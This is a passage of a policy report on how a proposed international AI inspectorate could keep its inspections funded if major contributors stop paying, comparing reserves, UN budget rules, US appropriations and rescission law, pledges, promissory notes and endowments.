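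### The IAEA's thirteen days

The IAEA's reserve fund holds 15.21 million euros, which would cover less than 13 days of its regular budget of 442.1 million. The agency's budget document for 2026 and 2027 calls this "a significant risk". In 2023 the agency came within weeks of missing its payroll. Members had a good opportunity to fix the problem in 2024, when they paid well and the agency's cash position was sound, but they voted to leave the fund as it was.

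After another shortage in late 2025, the agency's management proposed raising the fund to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about 37 million euros. The European Union supported the proposal in May 2026, and members are due to discuss the details in 2027. The United States and China would owe almost 10 million of the extra 22 million euros.

The larger fund would still have covered less than a third of the 124.2 million euros outstanding from 2025. It would be enough if most large payers were a few weeks late, which may have been the usual problem when members chose the fund's present size.

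### The rule on unspent money

Until this summer, the UN had to credit members for unspent money, even money it had never received, so one year's shortage could lead to several years of shortages. According to PassBlue, the OECD and NATO return only real cash surpluses.

Suppose the Example inspectorate followed the UN's old rule, the United States and China paid nothing, and management spent exactly what came in. In the first year the inspectorate would receive 174 million dollars and leave 126 million of its budget unspent. It would then have to credit the 126 million to its members, 27.7 million of it to the United States, 25.2 million to China and 73.1 million to the others. In the second year the other members would subtract their credits and pay only 101 million. The inspectorate would underspend by 199 million, creating larger credits for the third year.

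| Year of the stop | Cash received under the old rule, million dollars | Cash received if members get no such credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 174 |
| 2 | 101 | 174 |
| 3 | 59 | 174 |
| 4 | 34 | 174 |
| 5 | 20 | 174 |

Each year's income is 58 percent of the previous year's, because the other members' share of the budget is 58 percent. By the fifth year the inspectorate could afford about five weeks of core work, even though the other members would have paid every bill in full and on time. The UN's cycle is slower, since credits for 2024 came off the bills for 2026, and the UN recovers some arrears, but its finances were heading in the same direction. In October 2025 Ramanathan asked the General Assembly to suspend the return of 298.9 million dollars. Credits went back to members in 2026 anyway and came to 9.3 percent of a year's regular budget, according to confidential documents that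 PassBlue saw.

### The reform of 30 June 2026

On 30 June 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a new method for returning credits to members, without a vote. *Credit-return methodology* (2026) separates credits backed by cash from those that are not. Members still get back money that the UN received for a year and did not spend, as well as extra income and sums it had set aside for commitments it later cancelled. The UN subtracts a member's credits from any arrears.

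The UN now records credits that result from non-payment in separate accounts instead of paying them out. Ramanathan described them as a debt the UN will settle once the missing dues arrive, according to PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026).

The reform cut the amount Ramanathan expects to return from 1.5 billion dollars within a year to about 320 million, according to a UN report of the meeting. Without the reform, the regular budget alone would have lost 420 million dollars in January 2027, or 13 percent of the 2026 budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

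The new method, however, is a four-year trial that began with the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. The length was a compromise between the three years developing countries wanted and the five the United States proposed. In the session that opens in September 2028, the Assembly will decide whether to keep the method. An AI inspectorate should have the rule in its permanent financial regulations from the start, before any member has credits to lose.

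Russia joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate said that earlier measures, including an increase in the working capital fund, had not dealt with the root cause, which was that certain states refused to pay. He also argued that the resolution's phrase "external financial constraints" covers sanctions that stop a willing government from transferring its dues, according to the transcript of the UN's *Fifth Committee, 33rd plenary meeting*. His first point is correct, since the reform brings in no new money and only stops a shortage from growing by itself.

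A drafter copying the resolution should change its rule on excess cash. If the UN collects more in a year than that year's assessment, counting late payments of old debts, it must return the excess to members. An inspectorate that had emptied its reserve during a payment stop would need that money to refill it, so its rules should send overdue contributions to the reserve first and credit members only when the reserve is full.

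### How large a reserve

If the United States and China both stopped paying, the Example inspectorate would fall 126 million dollars short each year at full spending. A reserve would last much longer if management cut everything except core inspection work at the end of March in the first year. The table shows when the money would run out if the reserve started at the same share of the budget as the IAEA's or the UN's.

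| Reserve, million dollars | Full spending throughout | Only core work from 1 April of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (IAEA today) | Mid-August, year 1 | Mid-October, year 1 |
| 22 (UN) | Late August, year 1 | Early November, year 1 |
| 25 (IAEA proposal) | End of August, year 1 | Mid-November, year 1 |
| 126 | End of July, year 2 | Late December, year 4 |
| 252 | End of July, year 3 | Mid-December, year 9 |

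With the early cut, about 155 million would keep the inspectors at work for five years. If management waited a year to cut, it would need 230 million for the same result.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the inspectorate can do without the other 100 million a year. Inspectors need a payroll office, computers and a building, and the IAEA spends 22 percent of its operating budget on management and administration. If 30 million of the Example inspectorate's other spending proved essential, a reserve of 126 million would run out in late December of the second year instead of the fourth.

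A stop like the recent American one at the UN would be easier to survive. Suppose the United States pays nothing for 20 months and then pays one year's dues, while China pays each October. With a reserve of 126 million, the inspectorate could keep spending in full, but it would have only a few weeks of cash left when the American money arrived in September of the second year. It would end that year with 60 million in reserve, and the United States would still owe it 66 million.

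If members funded a reserve of 126 million according to the UN scale, each would deposit about five months' dues. The United States would put in 27.7 million and China 25.2 million. The best time to collect each deposit is before the treaty takes effect for that member, because both governments want something from the inspectorate at that point. If members spread the payments over five years, their annual bills would rise by only 8.4 percent, but just one-fifth of the money would be in the bank if a payment stop came in the second year.

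Saving up surpluses would take too long. An inspectorate that underspent its budget by 1 percent each year would need 42 years to collect 126 million.

### Who may draw on it, and for what

If the board had to approve each withdrawal by consensus, the states that caused the shortage could block it. The chief financial officer should therefore be able to draw on the reserve without a vote whenever cash falls below, say, 45 days of core spending. An outside auditor could confirm the figure and report it to members. Management might still use the reserve to put off unpopular cuts, so the rules should also specify what happens to spending once withdrawals begin.

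The UN has no such order of priority. It sets a target for how much spending to hold back, then freezes recruitment and delays expenditure. In 2025 the target rose from $400 million to about $600 million within a few months. Investigations have suffered along with everything else. The closest thing the UN Secretariat has to inspections is probably its inquiries into atrocities in particular countries. These have halved their monitoring and reporting capacity, according to *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis*, published by ISHR, a Geneva group that campaigns for human rights defenders.

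The IAEA's Director General needs the board's approval to move money between the main sections of the budget, one of which is nuclear verification. This check is sensible in a normal year, but in a payment stop management would have to wait for the board's agreement before moving training money to inspections.

An AI inspectorate could decide in advance which spending to protect if a member stops paying. It would fund inspectors' salaries, travel and monitoring data first, then the payroll, security and computing that inspectors depend on, and then contracts it cannot cancel. Meetings, publications and training would come last. Cuts would begin automatically if a member owing more than 10 percent of the budget had not paid by the end of March. China would trigger this rule every year because it pays in the autumn, so the rules would need an exception for a government that gives a payment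 date in writing and kept to the one it gave the year before.

Developing countries would object to this order, with some reason. At the IAEA, the G-77 and China insist that the budget should give equal weight to safeguards, safety and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Many developing countries would join an AI inspectorate for training and technical help, and would lose those programs in a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. Spending 10 million dollars a year from the reserve to protect training seems reasonable in return for their votes.

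### Borrowing

The UN cannot borrow from outside, its spokesman told PassBlue, so its emergency loans all came from its own accounts. An inspectorate that could borrow from banks could manage with a smaller reserve if payments were late, but not if they stopped. If the United States paid nothing and China paid on 29 October, the Example inspectorate would need up to 74 million dollars between the end of July and that date. At 5 percent interest, the loan would cost about half a million dollars. A bank would probably lend the first 60 million, which China's payment would cover, but repayment of the remaining 14 million would depend on Washington.

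Borrowing through a long payment stop would move the shortage into later years. After two years without American and Chinese money, the inspectorate would owe 252 million plus interest, and American law would bar Washington from paying its share of the interest. The treaty could restrict borrowing to loans against contributions that a government has confirmed in writing, with repayment within 12 months.

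### Where to keep the money

A reserve is useful only if the inspectorate can get at it. The United States is the government most likely to stop paying, and it also has the most power over international banking. Banks usually settle dollar payments through the United States, even between foreign parties, so American sanctions can block money that the United States doesn't own.

Some UN members have already had this problem when paying their dues. According to a UN record, one delegate told the General Assembly's budget committee in October 2025 that, for the first time in many years, his country had been unable to pay its annual contribution because of an American financial embargo.

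The International Criminal Court in The Hague shows how sanctions can threaten an institution's use of its own money. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed an order that let his government freeze the assets of the court's officials and forbid Americans to provide them with services. The court had prepared by paying its staff three months' salary in advance. In September 2025, when it feared sanctions against the whole institution, it paid salaries for the rest of the year early. Neither Britain nor the Netherlands, the court's host, had imposed sanctions, but the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his bank accounts in Britain. Banks everywhere do business in dollars and avoid customers who might put their access to the American market at risk.

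Paying salaries early is a good emergency measure, but the organization must already have the cash. Three months of core work would cost the Example inspectorate 50 million dollars, five times what it would hold in a fund on the IAEA's scale. Advance pay doesn't cover plane tickets or software in the fourth month, and it reaches employees only if their banks still accept them as customers. Sanctions that make banks turn employees away could also force American inspectors to resign, which would be a serious loss for a body that needs people who understand American chips.

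An AI inspectorate should keep its reserve outside the United States and China, and split it between at least two countries. Accounts at central banks would be safer than commercial ones because central banks don't depend on American customers, though they would still face political pressure. The host country's agreement with the inspectorate should protect the accounts from seizure by courts and creditors. US Treasury bills are the usual way to hold spare cash, but the American government could refuse to redeem them. Short-term German or Japanese government debt would do nearly as well.

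The inspectorate should hold its reserve mostly in the currencies in which it pays its staff. The IAEA, whose staff are mainly in Vienna, bills its members about 86 percent in euros and 14 percent in dollars. If the Example inspectorate held 126 million dollars' worth of euros but paid its bills in dollars, a 10 percent fall in the euro against the dollar would reduce the reserve by two weeks of full spending.

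### The objection from punctual payers

Governments that pay on time object that a reserve hides the damage that non-payment does, which makes it easier for a debtor to keep withholding payment, and that it uses other members' money to do so. Eugene Chen, the UN finance researcher, told PassBlue that members similarly feared the credits reform would make non-payment normal and take away refunds that governments with clean payment records regard as theirs.

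There is some evidence that members pay when an organization warns that it is running out of money. The IAEA came close to insolvency in 2023, which led to what Grossi called an "overwhelming response" from members the next year. In 2026, the UN had its best April collection in 20 years as its warnings grew more urgent, and by the start of June Japan had paid its dues and China had sent $844 million for peacekeeping. All of these members might have paid more slowly if the organizations had held comfortable reserves.

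Alarm about a shutdown seems to work best on governments that intend to pay. The UN's reserves were already exhausted when the United States failed to pay in 2025, and the threat of a shutdown did not bring in the money that year. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that Washington would go on using its dues "as leverage" for UN reform, PassBlue reports. For such a government, an empty reserve makes withholding more effective, because the organization has to give in sooner. An inspectorate that can keep working for four years after a payment stop has less reason to bargain over its findings.

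The reserve's cost to members that pay on time depends on whose deposits are used first. In a fund of 126 million dollars, these members would deposit 73 million and the United States and China 53 million. The inspectorate should draw on a debtor's own deposit first. If both countries stopped paying and the inspectorate kept spending in full, the other members' deposits would then be untouched until the missing dues exceeded five months' worth. Until then, those members would lose only the return they could have earned elsewhere, about 2 million dollars a year at 3 percent. At the rates the International Telecommunication Union charges, China would owe the inspectorate roughly the same amount in interest for paying in late October, and the inspectorate could pass that on to members that paid on time.

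After that, the objection is correct, and the other members are paying for the defaulters. Japan would deposit 8.7 million dollars and might never get it back. The inspectorate should count what it spends from members' deposits as a debt that the defaulting state owes them, and repay the members from the first arrears it receives. Members should also have to vote before they pay in any more. They would then decide every few years whether inspections of American and Chinese data centers were still worth paying for without American and Chinese money.

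## Multi-year commitments and annual appropriations

A reserve keeps inspectors at work until a missing contribution arrives. Even if a treaty obliges the United States to pay, Congress decides each year how much money to appropriate, and the president in practice decides whether to release it.

The US Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only if Congress has appropriated it by law. A treaty becomes American law when the Senate approves it and the president ratifies it, but it cannot appropriate money, because the House of Representatives, which must agree to all spending, has no part in making treaties. The Antideficiency Act also forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not granted. The State Department could therefore accept a $66 million bill from the Example inspectorate every January and have no money to pay it.

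American negotiators often ask for the phrase "subject to the availability of funds" in agreements that cost money. The drafter of an inspectorate's treaty should refuse this phrase for assessed contributions. Otherwise, Washington could argue that a year without an appropriation created no arrears, and that it therefore keeps its vote and owes nothing later.

### From the bill to the bank

The State Department normally pays the UN's regular-budget bill from the following US budget year's money. It should therefore have paid the 2025 bill from the budget for 2026, a budget year that began on 1 October 2025.

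| Step | Who decides | The UN's bill for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | UN General Assembly | Due early in 2025 |
| Budget request | President | May 2025: nothing for the UN's regular budget |
| Appropriation | Congress | 3 February 2026: 1.39 billion dollars for dues to all organizations |
| Release | Office of Management and Budget, in the White House | By early August 2026 |
| Commitment | State Department | 4 August 2026: tells Congress it will pay 725 million |
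| Transfer | State Department | 15 September 2026 |

The president requested 263.8 million dollars for all dues, with nothing for the UN. Cogan (2025), in *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations*, notes that the administration did not explain how this was consistent with the duty to pay under the UN Charter. Congress disregarded the request. It granted enough to cover every treaty contribution paid from the account for dues, except those to organizations the United States had left, according to *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* (2026) by USGLC, a coalition that lobbies for foreign aid.

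Congress was late, though. The government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, and a stopgap law then kept spending at the old level until the end of January. If the United States alone failed to pay, the Example inspectorate's cash would last until 12 October. American money granted on 1 October would arrive days before the cash ran out, but any delay in Congress would use up that margin. A new inspectorate would be even worse off in its first year, because stopgap laws usually forbid spending on anything that Congress did not fund the year before.

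The longest wait came after Congress had acted. *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri, 2026) reports that the United States made a single payment of 160 million dollars in February 2026. It paid nothing more until September. Some Republicans in Congress objected even to the August notice because they thought it too soft on the UN. *Дюжаррик* (Карымова, 2026), a report for the Russian news site Vesti, quotes the UN's spokesman as saying that the 725 million dollars arrived on a Tuesday, which was 15 September, two weeks before the American budget year ended.

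The executive branch has this much discretion partly because Congress rarely grants money to an organization by name. Congress puts one sum into an account that pays dues to more than 40 bodies, and the State Department divides it, often with little or no consultation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2024). An administration that disliked the inspectorate could pay the other bodies and withhold its dues without disobeying any instruction from Congress. Congress could prevent this by giving the inspectorate its own line in the appropriations law.

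The White House budget office then releases the money in schedules, which it can revise and whose footnotes can attach legally binding conditions to a line. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* shows the seventh version of one schedule, which includes $95 million for the IAEA from an account separate from the one that pays UN dues. An inspectorate would have to follow these revisions to know when its money was coming.

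### Where payments have stopped

After Ronald Reagan withheld money from the UN in the 1980s, the State Department began paying certain dues a year late. *United Nations Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists this among the reasons for American arrears today. To pay on time again, Congress would have to fund two years' dues from one budget, which is probably why no Congress has done it. If Washington treated the Example inspectorate the same way, 66 million dollars would always be outstanding, even in years when American officials believed they had paid everything. That would use up more than half of a 126 million dollar reserve before anyone stopped paying.

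In 1994, Congress also limited American payments to 25 percent of the UN's peacekeeping budget, when the UN was charging the United States over 30 percent. Congress temporarily raised the limit from 2001 to 2016, which kept payments closer to the bills, and then let it fall back. The Better World Campaign, which promotes American funding of the UN, reports in *How the U.S. Invests in a Better World* that the unpaid difference since 2017 has grown to more than 1.5 billion dollars. That is about half of the American peacekeeping debt.

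A rescission cancels money that Congress has already granted. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can propose one and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. A bill accepting the proposal follows an expedited procedure and needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If Congress does not pass the bill, the president must release the money.

In July 2025 Congress accepted a president's proposal to cancel money it had already approved, for the first time since 1999. It cancelled 201.8 million dollars for dues and 361.2 million for peacekeeping, along with all 436.9 million of that year's core voluntary contributions to UN bodies. By then the Trump administration had paid nothing from the dues account since taking office. Cogan found in the spending records that the only spending from the account that budget year came in Joe Biden's last months.

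On 28 August 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel another 4.9 billion dollars, including 520.5 million for dues and 392.5 million for peacekeeping. The administration could withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considered the request. The money expired on 30 September, before the 45 days ended, so the cut didn't need Congress's approval. No president had used this maneuver, called a "pocket rescission", in nearly 50 years. Together with the July law, it removed roughly 45 percent of the year's money for dues and peacekeeping. The administration did transfer the remaining peacekeeping money, about 680 million dollars, to the UN in October.

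The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, considers pocket rescissions illegal. Its letter *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) argues that the act allows only temporary withholding and that the president may not let money expire unless Congress has cancelled it. The courts have not settled the matter. In September 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025) let the administration withhold 4 billion dollars in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. In what it called a preliminary view, the majority thought the act probably prevents the intended recipients from suing in the way the groups in this case had, and it gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the act expressly preserves everyone's legal claims and that the money would now be lost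 for good.

Roll Call's *Supreme Court allows US to cancel $4 billion in foreign aid funds* (2025) reports that the case did not cover about 900 million dollars for the UN and other organizations. So the Court did not consider unpaid dues, and it isn't clear who could sue over them. An inspectorate would be unwise to count on American judges, because its funding would be a matter of foreign affairs, where they are most reluctant to overrule a president.

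Donald Trump repeated the maneuver on 25 September 2026, with five days left in the budget year, this time against domestic programs worth more than 800 million dollars, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). Democrats want to restrict the practice in the next spending laws. *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that they failed to get such language into that summer's stopgap law.

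A pocket rescission works only on money with an expiry date. If Congress granted the Example inspectorate's 66 million dollars for one year and the president proposed on 20 August to cancel it, the 45 days would end on 4 October, after the money had expired. The inspectorate's members would still have a claim for the 66 million, but a later Congress would have to grant it again on top of the contribution due that year. If the money had no expiry date, the president would have to release it on 4 October or break the law openly. Congress already funds embassy construction this way.

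For 2026, Congress cut the time available to spend its 300 million dollars for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, from two years to one, to make the administration spend the money sooner. A shorter deadline may help when an administration wants to spend slowly, but if it doesn't want to spend at all, the money just expires a year earlier.

### The money for 2026 and 2027

The peacekeeping money for 2026 arrived even more slowly than the dues. Congress appropriated 1.23 billion dollars, and by mid-September the UN had reported receiving 102 million, about 8 percent.

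The law also withholds 10 percent of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports progress on matters such as audits and whistleblower protection. It requires every organization that receives American money to sign an agreement giving American auditors timely access to its financial data. By June 2026 no UN body had signed one, the Congressional Research Service reports. An AI inspectorate could accept audits of its accounts, but it would have to keep the auditors from seeing what its inspectors learn in Chinese data centers.

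The shortage at the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, is harder to explain. The president's 2026 request included money for the OPCW and the IAEA, which he said were among the few organizations that made America safer, and Congress granted more than he asked for. But by mid-October the OPCW had received only a fifth of its American contribution. The money may have been held up between the White House and the State Department, or the department may have been waiting for the next year's budget, as it does with other dues. Either way, most of the money was late even though both the president and Congress had supported it.

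The prospects for 2027 are worse. The president has requested 292.4 million dollars for dues and nothing for peacekeeping. In July the House passed a bill with 799.7 million dollars for dues and peacekeeping combined but nothing for the UN's regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). A stopgap law keeps spending near the 2026 level until 11 December.

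### How China pays

China's budget year is the calendar year. The National People's Congress approves the central government's budget each March and has never rejected one. The published budget lists dues to international organizations separately from peacekeeping contributions. After the approval, the Ministry of Finance authorizes the other ministries to spend, so the money for a contribution should be available by late spring at the latest. The budget calendar doesn't explain why Beijing pays the UN in the autumn, whereas the American calendar partly explains Washington's delays. Outsiders don't know who decides on the date.

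China has no second branch of government that could refuse to release the money, so payment depends on one decision by the leadership. Beijing is therefore a more predictable payer than Washington as long as it wants to pay. But a Chinese law guaranteeing 20 years of contributions would add little, because nobody in China could enforce it against a leadership that had changed its mind. The commitments below therefore matter mainly for Washington, though those that give the inspectorate cash or a negotiable claim matter for Beijing too.

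### Money granted in advance

Congress sometimes grants money a year or more before an agency can spend it. It makes these advance appropriations for veterans' medical care so that hospitals stay open if the next budget is late. An advance appropriation for an inspectorate could similarly give the State Department the money for a January bill before the bill arrived.

Advance appropriations do not reliably protect funding from politics. Congress used to fund public broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield it from political pressure. The rescission law of July 2025 cancelled about 1.1 billion dollars already granted for 2026 and 2027, and the corporation that distributed the money shut down. Cancelling an advance appropriation takes a new law, which a president and a narrow majority in Congress can enact together, as they did in 2025. Without the president's support, a hostile Congress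 would need two-thirds of both houses. A president acting alone could also wait until the money became available and then let it expire.

### Twenty years of payments to Pacific islands

The strongest American promise to pay foreign governments is in the Compacts of Free Association with Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau. The three countries give the United States military access to a vast area of the Pacific and let it keep other countries' forces out, in return for grants and other help. In March 2024 Congress approved about 7.1 billion dollars for the period to 2043, in a law that supplies the money for all 20 years without further votes. Twenty years of the American contribution to the Example inspectorate would cost 1.32 billion dollars, less than a fifth of that.

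Palau's experience shows how much the form of a commitment matters. Palau and Washington signed an agreement on new funding in 2010, but Congress did not fully fund it until 2018 and gave Palau smaller sums year by year in the meantime. Renewal is not automatic either. The previous grants to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands ran out in September 2023, while Congress was still arguing over how to pay for new ones, and temporary laws covered the gap.

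If Congress turned against a standing law of this kind, it would have to repeal it, and the president could veto the repeal. Congress could attach the repeal to a bill that the president badly needed, but that takes more effort than leaving the payment out of an annual budget. A hostile president would have to refuse payments that the law requires and, if the money never expired, could not wait for it to lapse at the end of the year. If Congress and the president agreed, they could end the payments with a single repeal.

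Protection against one hostile branch of government is still valuable. In 2025 and 2026 Congress granted most of the money for UN dues, but the president withheld it. The Example inspectorate can pay for its core work as long as either large contributor pays, so an American law of this kind would keep the inspectors working even if China paid nothing.

Congress granted this treatment to three small countries because it wanted something from them that it could not easily get elsewhere. An inspectorate with access to Chinese data centers could make a similar case. The best time to make it is when the Senate considers the treaty. The other member states could insist that the treaty not take effect until Congress had passed the funding law.

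### Pledges every few years

Several international funds collect money in rounds called replenishments. Donors meet every three or four years, pledge money, and pay it in installments. For the United States, each installment still needs an appropriation. Washington has pledged 4.6 billion dollars over three years to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Congress provided 1.25 billion for the first year, as USGLC reports, so the next two would have to average about 1.7 billion to meet the pledge.

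A new president can also reduce a predecessor's pledge. In December 2024 Joe Biden's administration promised 4 billion dollars to the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Donald Trump's first budget after he returned to office proposed 3.2 billion.

The same fund accepts promissory notes from donors. A government deposits a note for the full amount of its contribution, and the World Bank cashes it in parts over several years as it needs the money. Until then, the donor keeps its cash and the interest on it. For an inspectorate, a note is safer than a pledge because the legislature must approve the money before the government hands over the note, and rescissions usually cancel only money that the government has not yet committed. A president could still refuse to honor a note, but that would be a default on a financial claim, which would alarm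 creditors much more than another year of UN arrears.

If members of the Example inspectorate had to deposit notes for the next two years' contributions, it would hold American notes for 132 million dollars and Chinese notes for 120 million. If both governments stopped replacing the notes but honored the old ones, inspections would continue at full spending for two years. If the governments refused to pay the notes, the inspectorate would be no better off than with unpaid bills, and no bank would lend it much against them.

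When Washington stretched out its payments to the World Bank's fund in the early 1980s, the agreement for that funding round let other donors hold back their own money in proportion. Governments like such clauses because they stop others from free riding. In an AI inspectorate, such a clause would be dangerous because it would give China a legal reason to stop paying as soon as the United States did.

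### Borrowing against pledges

Since 2006, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) has borrowed against donors' long-term pledges. Donors including Britain, France and Italy sign legally binding agreements to pay it fixed sums over periods that can run to 20 years or more. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those agreements, gives the money to Gavi for vaccines, and repays investors as the donors pay. The donors may pay less if poor countries fall far behind on debts to the International Monetary Fund, but not because a new government no longer wants to fund vaccines.

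IFFIm is a separate company from Gavi, so investors would have no claim on Gavi if a donor defaulted. An inspectorate would need the same separation, or its creditors would have first claim on other members' contributions during a payment stop.

If the United States pledged five years of contributions in this way, a facility could raise about 286 million dollars by selling bonds at 5 percent interest, backed by 330 million in later payments. Held in reserve, that money would cover the gap of 26 million a year in core work for 11 years if management made its cuts at once. This would reverse the method's original purpose, since IFFIm borrows to spend money early. The reserve would earn perhaps 4 percent while the bonds cost 5, a loss of 2 or 3 million in the first year.

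Neither the United States nor China is an IFFIm donor. The obstacle for Washington is the rule against promising money that Congress has not appropriated. To sign a binding five-year pledge, the State Department would need an appropriation for the full 330 million dollars at the start. If Congress were willing to appropriate that sum, it could pay the inspectorate directly and save the interest. Investors would also consider the risk that Washington might not pay, and after 2025 they would probably charge more to lend against a US pledge than against a British or French one.

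For the United States, the commitments compare as follows:

| Commitment | A hostile president alone | A hostile Congress alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Can stop it by letting it expire | Can stop it by granting nothing | Can stop it |
| Advance appropriation | Can stop it once the money becomes available | Needs a two-thirds majority | Can stop it, as in 2025 |
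| Standing law, money without expiry date | Can stop it only by defying the law | Needs a two-thirds majority | Can stop it by repeal |
| Replenishment pledge | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it |
| Promissory note already deposited | Can stop it only by default | Very unlikely to stop it | Can stop it by default |
| Bonds already sold against a pledge | Cannot take back the cash | Cannot take back the cash | Cannot take back the cash |

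One Congress cannot prevent the next from changing its laws. A drafter can make a payment stop slower and more embarrassing, and can require two branches to agree on it, but only money already handed over is beyond a legislature's reach. The Compacts of Free Association apply this on a small scale by putting part of the American money into trust funds for Pacific island states. Congress can repeal the remaining grants but cannot rescind what those funds already hold.

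## Paying for inspections from an endowment

The Pacific trust funds work like endowments. An endowment is capital that an organization invests, spending only part of the return each year. A large enough endowment could pay an AI inspectorate's inspectors for as long as the United States and China refused to contribute. But this takes a lot of capital. If the inspectorate spends 4 percent of the fund each year, it needs 25 dollars of capital for every dollar of annual spending, so replacing a member's dues means collecting 25 years of them in advance.

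### How much capital

The share that the organization spends each year is called the payout rate. It has to stay well below the return on the investments, because the fund must also grow with prices. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and the payout is 4 percent, the investments must earn a little over 7 percent after fees, or the fund will buy less each year. The Example inspectorate would need this much capital (millions of dollars):

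| What the endowment pays for | Yearly sum | Capital at a 3 percent payout | At 4 percent | At 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole budget | 300 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| The American and Chinese shares | 126 | 4,200 | 3,150 | 2,520 |
| The gap in core work when both stop paying | 26 | 867 | 650 | 520 |
| The same gap, if 30 million of other spending proves essential | 56 | 1,867 | 1,400 | 1,120 |

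A drafter could plausibly hope to raise $650 million. If management waited until the end of March to cut other spending, the extra $25 million would have to come out of the endowment's capital.

Even a 4 percent payout may be optimistic. The Crop Trust in Bonn, which supports the world's seed collections from an endowment, caps withdrawals at 4 percent of the fund's average value over three years. It aims to earn at least 4 percent above inflation, according to its *2025 Financial Statements*. An external review published by the Crop Trust (2025) puts the average return from 2016 to 2024 at 4.38 percent a year. American prices rose by a little over 3 percent a year in that time, so the real return was only about 1 percent. The review calls the result broadly in line with the goal, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. A fund that earned 1 percent above inflation and paid out 4 percent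 would lose more than a quarter of its real value in ten years.

Markets can also fall just before a payment stop. The Crop Trust's fund shrank from 366 million dollars at the end of 2020 to 277 million two years later, although donors were still adding to it. If the Example inspectorate's 650 million fell by the same proportion, a 4 percent payout would provide under 20 million a year, leaving core work 6 million short. The rules should then allow management to exceed the payout rate. Even with returns of only 1 percent above inflation, the shrunken fund could pay the full 26 million a year for about 21 years.

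An inspectorate would need the endowment's return only during a payment stop, so it could reinvest the return in normal years. That would help with a bigger problem, the growth in its work. If the number of inspected sites grew as fast as the IAEA's and the budget grew with it, the gap in core work would reach about 72 million dollars a year after ten years, in today's prices. Covering that gap would take an endowment of 1.8 billion dollars. The original 650 million, reinvested for ten years at 4 percent above inflation, would have grown to about 960 million and could cover roughly half of the gap. A 10 percent ceiling on any state's share would close the gap without any capital.

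An endowment is expensive protection against short stops. A reserve of about 155 million, a quarter of the price of an endowment, would carry the Example inspectorate through five years. But stops can last much longer. UNESCO went without American dues for about 12 years after 2011, part of that time because the United States had left. A reserve for 12 years would cost about 340 million, and a government could still wait for it to run out.

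### What other organizations have raised

The Crop Trust is the closest model, because it set out to raise capital from governments for work that cannot safely pause. Seven states founded it in October 2004. The Crop Trust (2017) calculated that the global system of seed collections would cost 34 million dollars a year and so needed an endowment of 850 million. The Crop Trust's *Future Funding of CGIAR Genebanks* (2018) set a target of 500 million by 2022, enough for the international collections that the UN's seed treaty covers. In 2022 the trust had little more than half of that.

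The Crop Trust's endowment held 398 million dollars at the end of 2025, according to the trust's *Finance and Investment*, and paid out about 10 million that year. After 21 years, it had reached 47 percent of its 850 million target. The trust now aims for 625 million by 2030, so the fund would have to grow by about 45 million a year. Donors added 37.7 million in 2024, the most in any year of the past decade, and 57,000 dollars in 2025.

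The trust also borrowed money to invest. In 2017 the German development bank KfW lent it 50 million euros on easy terms, and the trust planned to keep whatever it earned above the cost of the loan. It decided to repay the rest early, in 2026, and the gains added about 5.5 million dollars to the endowment. An inspectorate could not expect to raise much this way, even on easy terms.

The United Nations University, a Tokyo-based network of 13 research institutes, got much of its capital at the start, when host governments, beginning with Japan, endowed the early institutes. Later hosts agreed only to cover running costs for a fixed period. The university expects 35.9 million dollars from its endowment for 2026 and 2027, about 30 percent of its budget, according to its *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025). It withdraws 4.5 percent of the endowment a year,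 which implies a fund of about 400 million dollars.

The university receives no assessed contributions, so the UN's cash crisis has not affected it directly. Its two-year budget is 4 percent larger than the previous estimate, while the UN was cutting its own. Its institutes with little capital are more exposed because they depend on donors whose priorities change. The university's governing council now urges caution about opening new institutes unless the host brings a substantial endowment. An AI inspectorate should likewise ask for its capital before it opens.

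The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, raised its capital fastest because it already owned gold it could sell. In 2008 its board decided to put at least 6.8 billion dollars of profits from gold sales into an endowment, AFP reported. The IMF then sold an eighth of its gold. Such sales need 85 percent of the vote, according to Global Issues' *It's Time to Unbury the IMF's Hidden Gold* (2025), and the United States holds more than 15 percent, so it could have blocked them.

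The IMF (2026) reports that the endowment was worth 11.3 billion dollars at the end of January 2026. It grew this large partly because the IMF waited about 15 years after the gold sales before withdrawing any money. The first payout, in July 2025, was 200 million dollars. According to the IMF's *The Fund's Income Position for FY 2026* (2026), the next was 208 million, which is less than 2 percent of the endowment and about an eighth of the IMF's running costs. At that payout rate, the Example inspectorate would need an endowment of 1.4 billion dollars to cover its gap of 26 million. It would have no gold to sell, but it could build the endowment by saving part of the income from a levy on AI chips.

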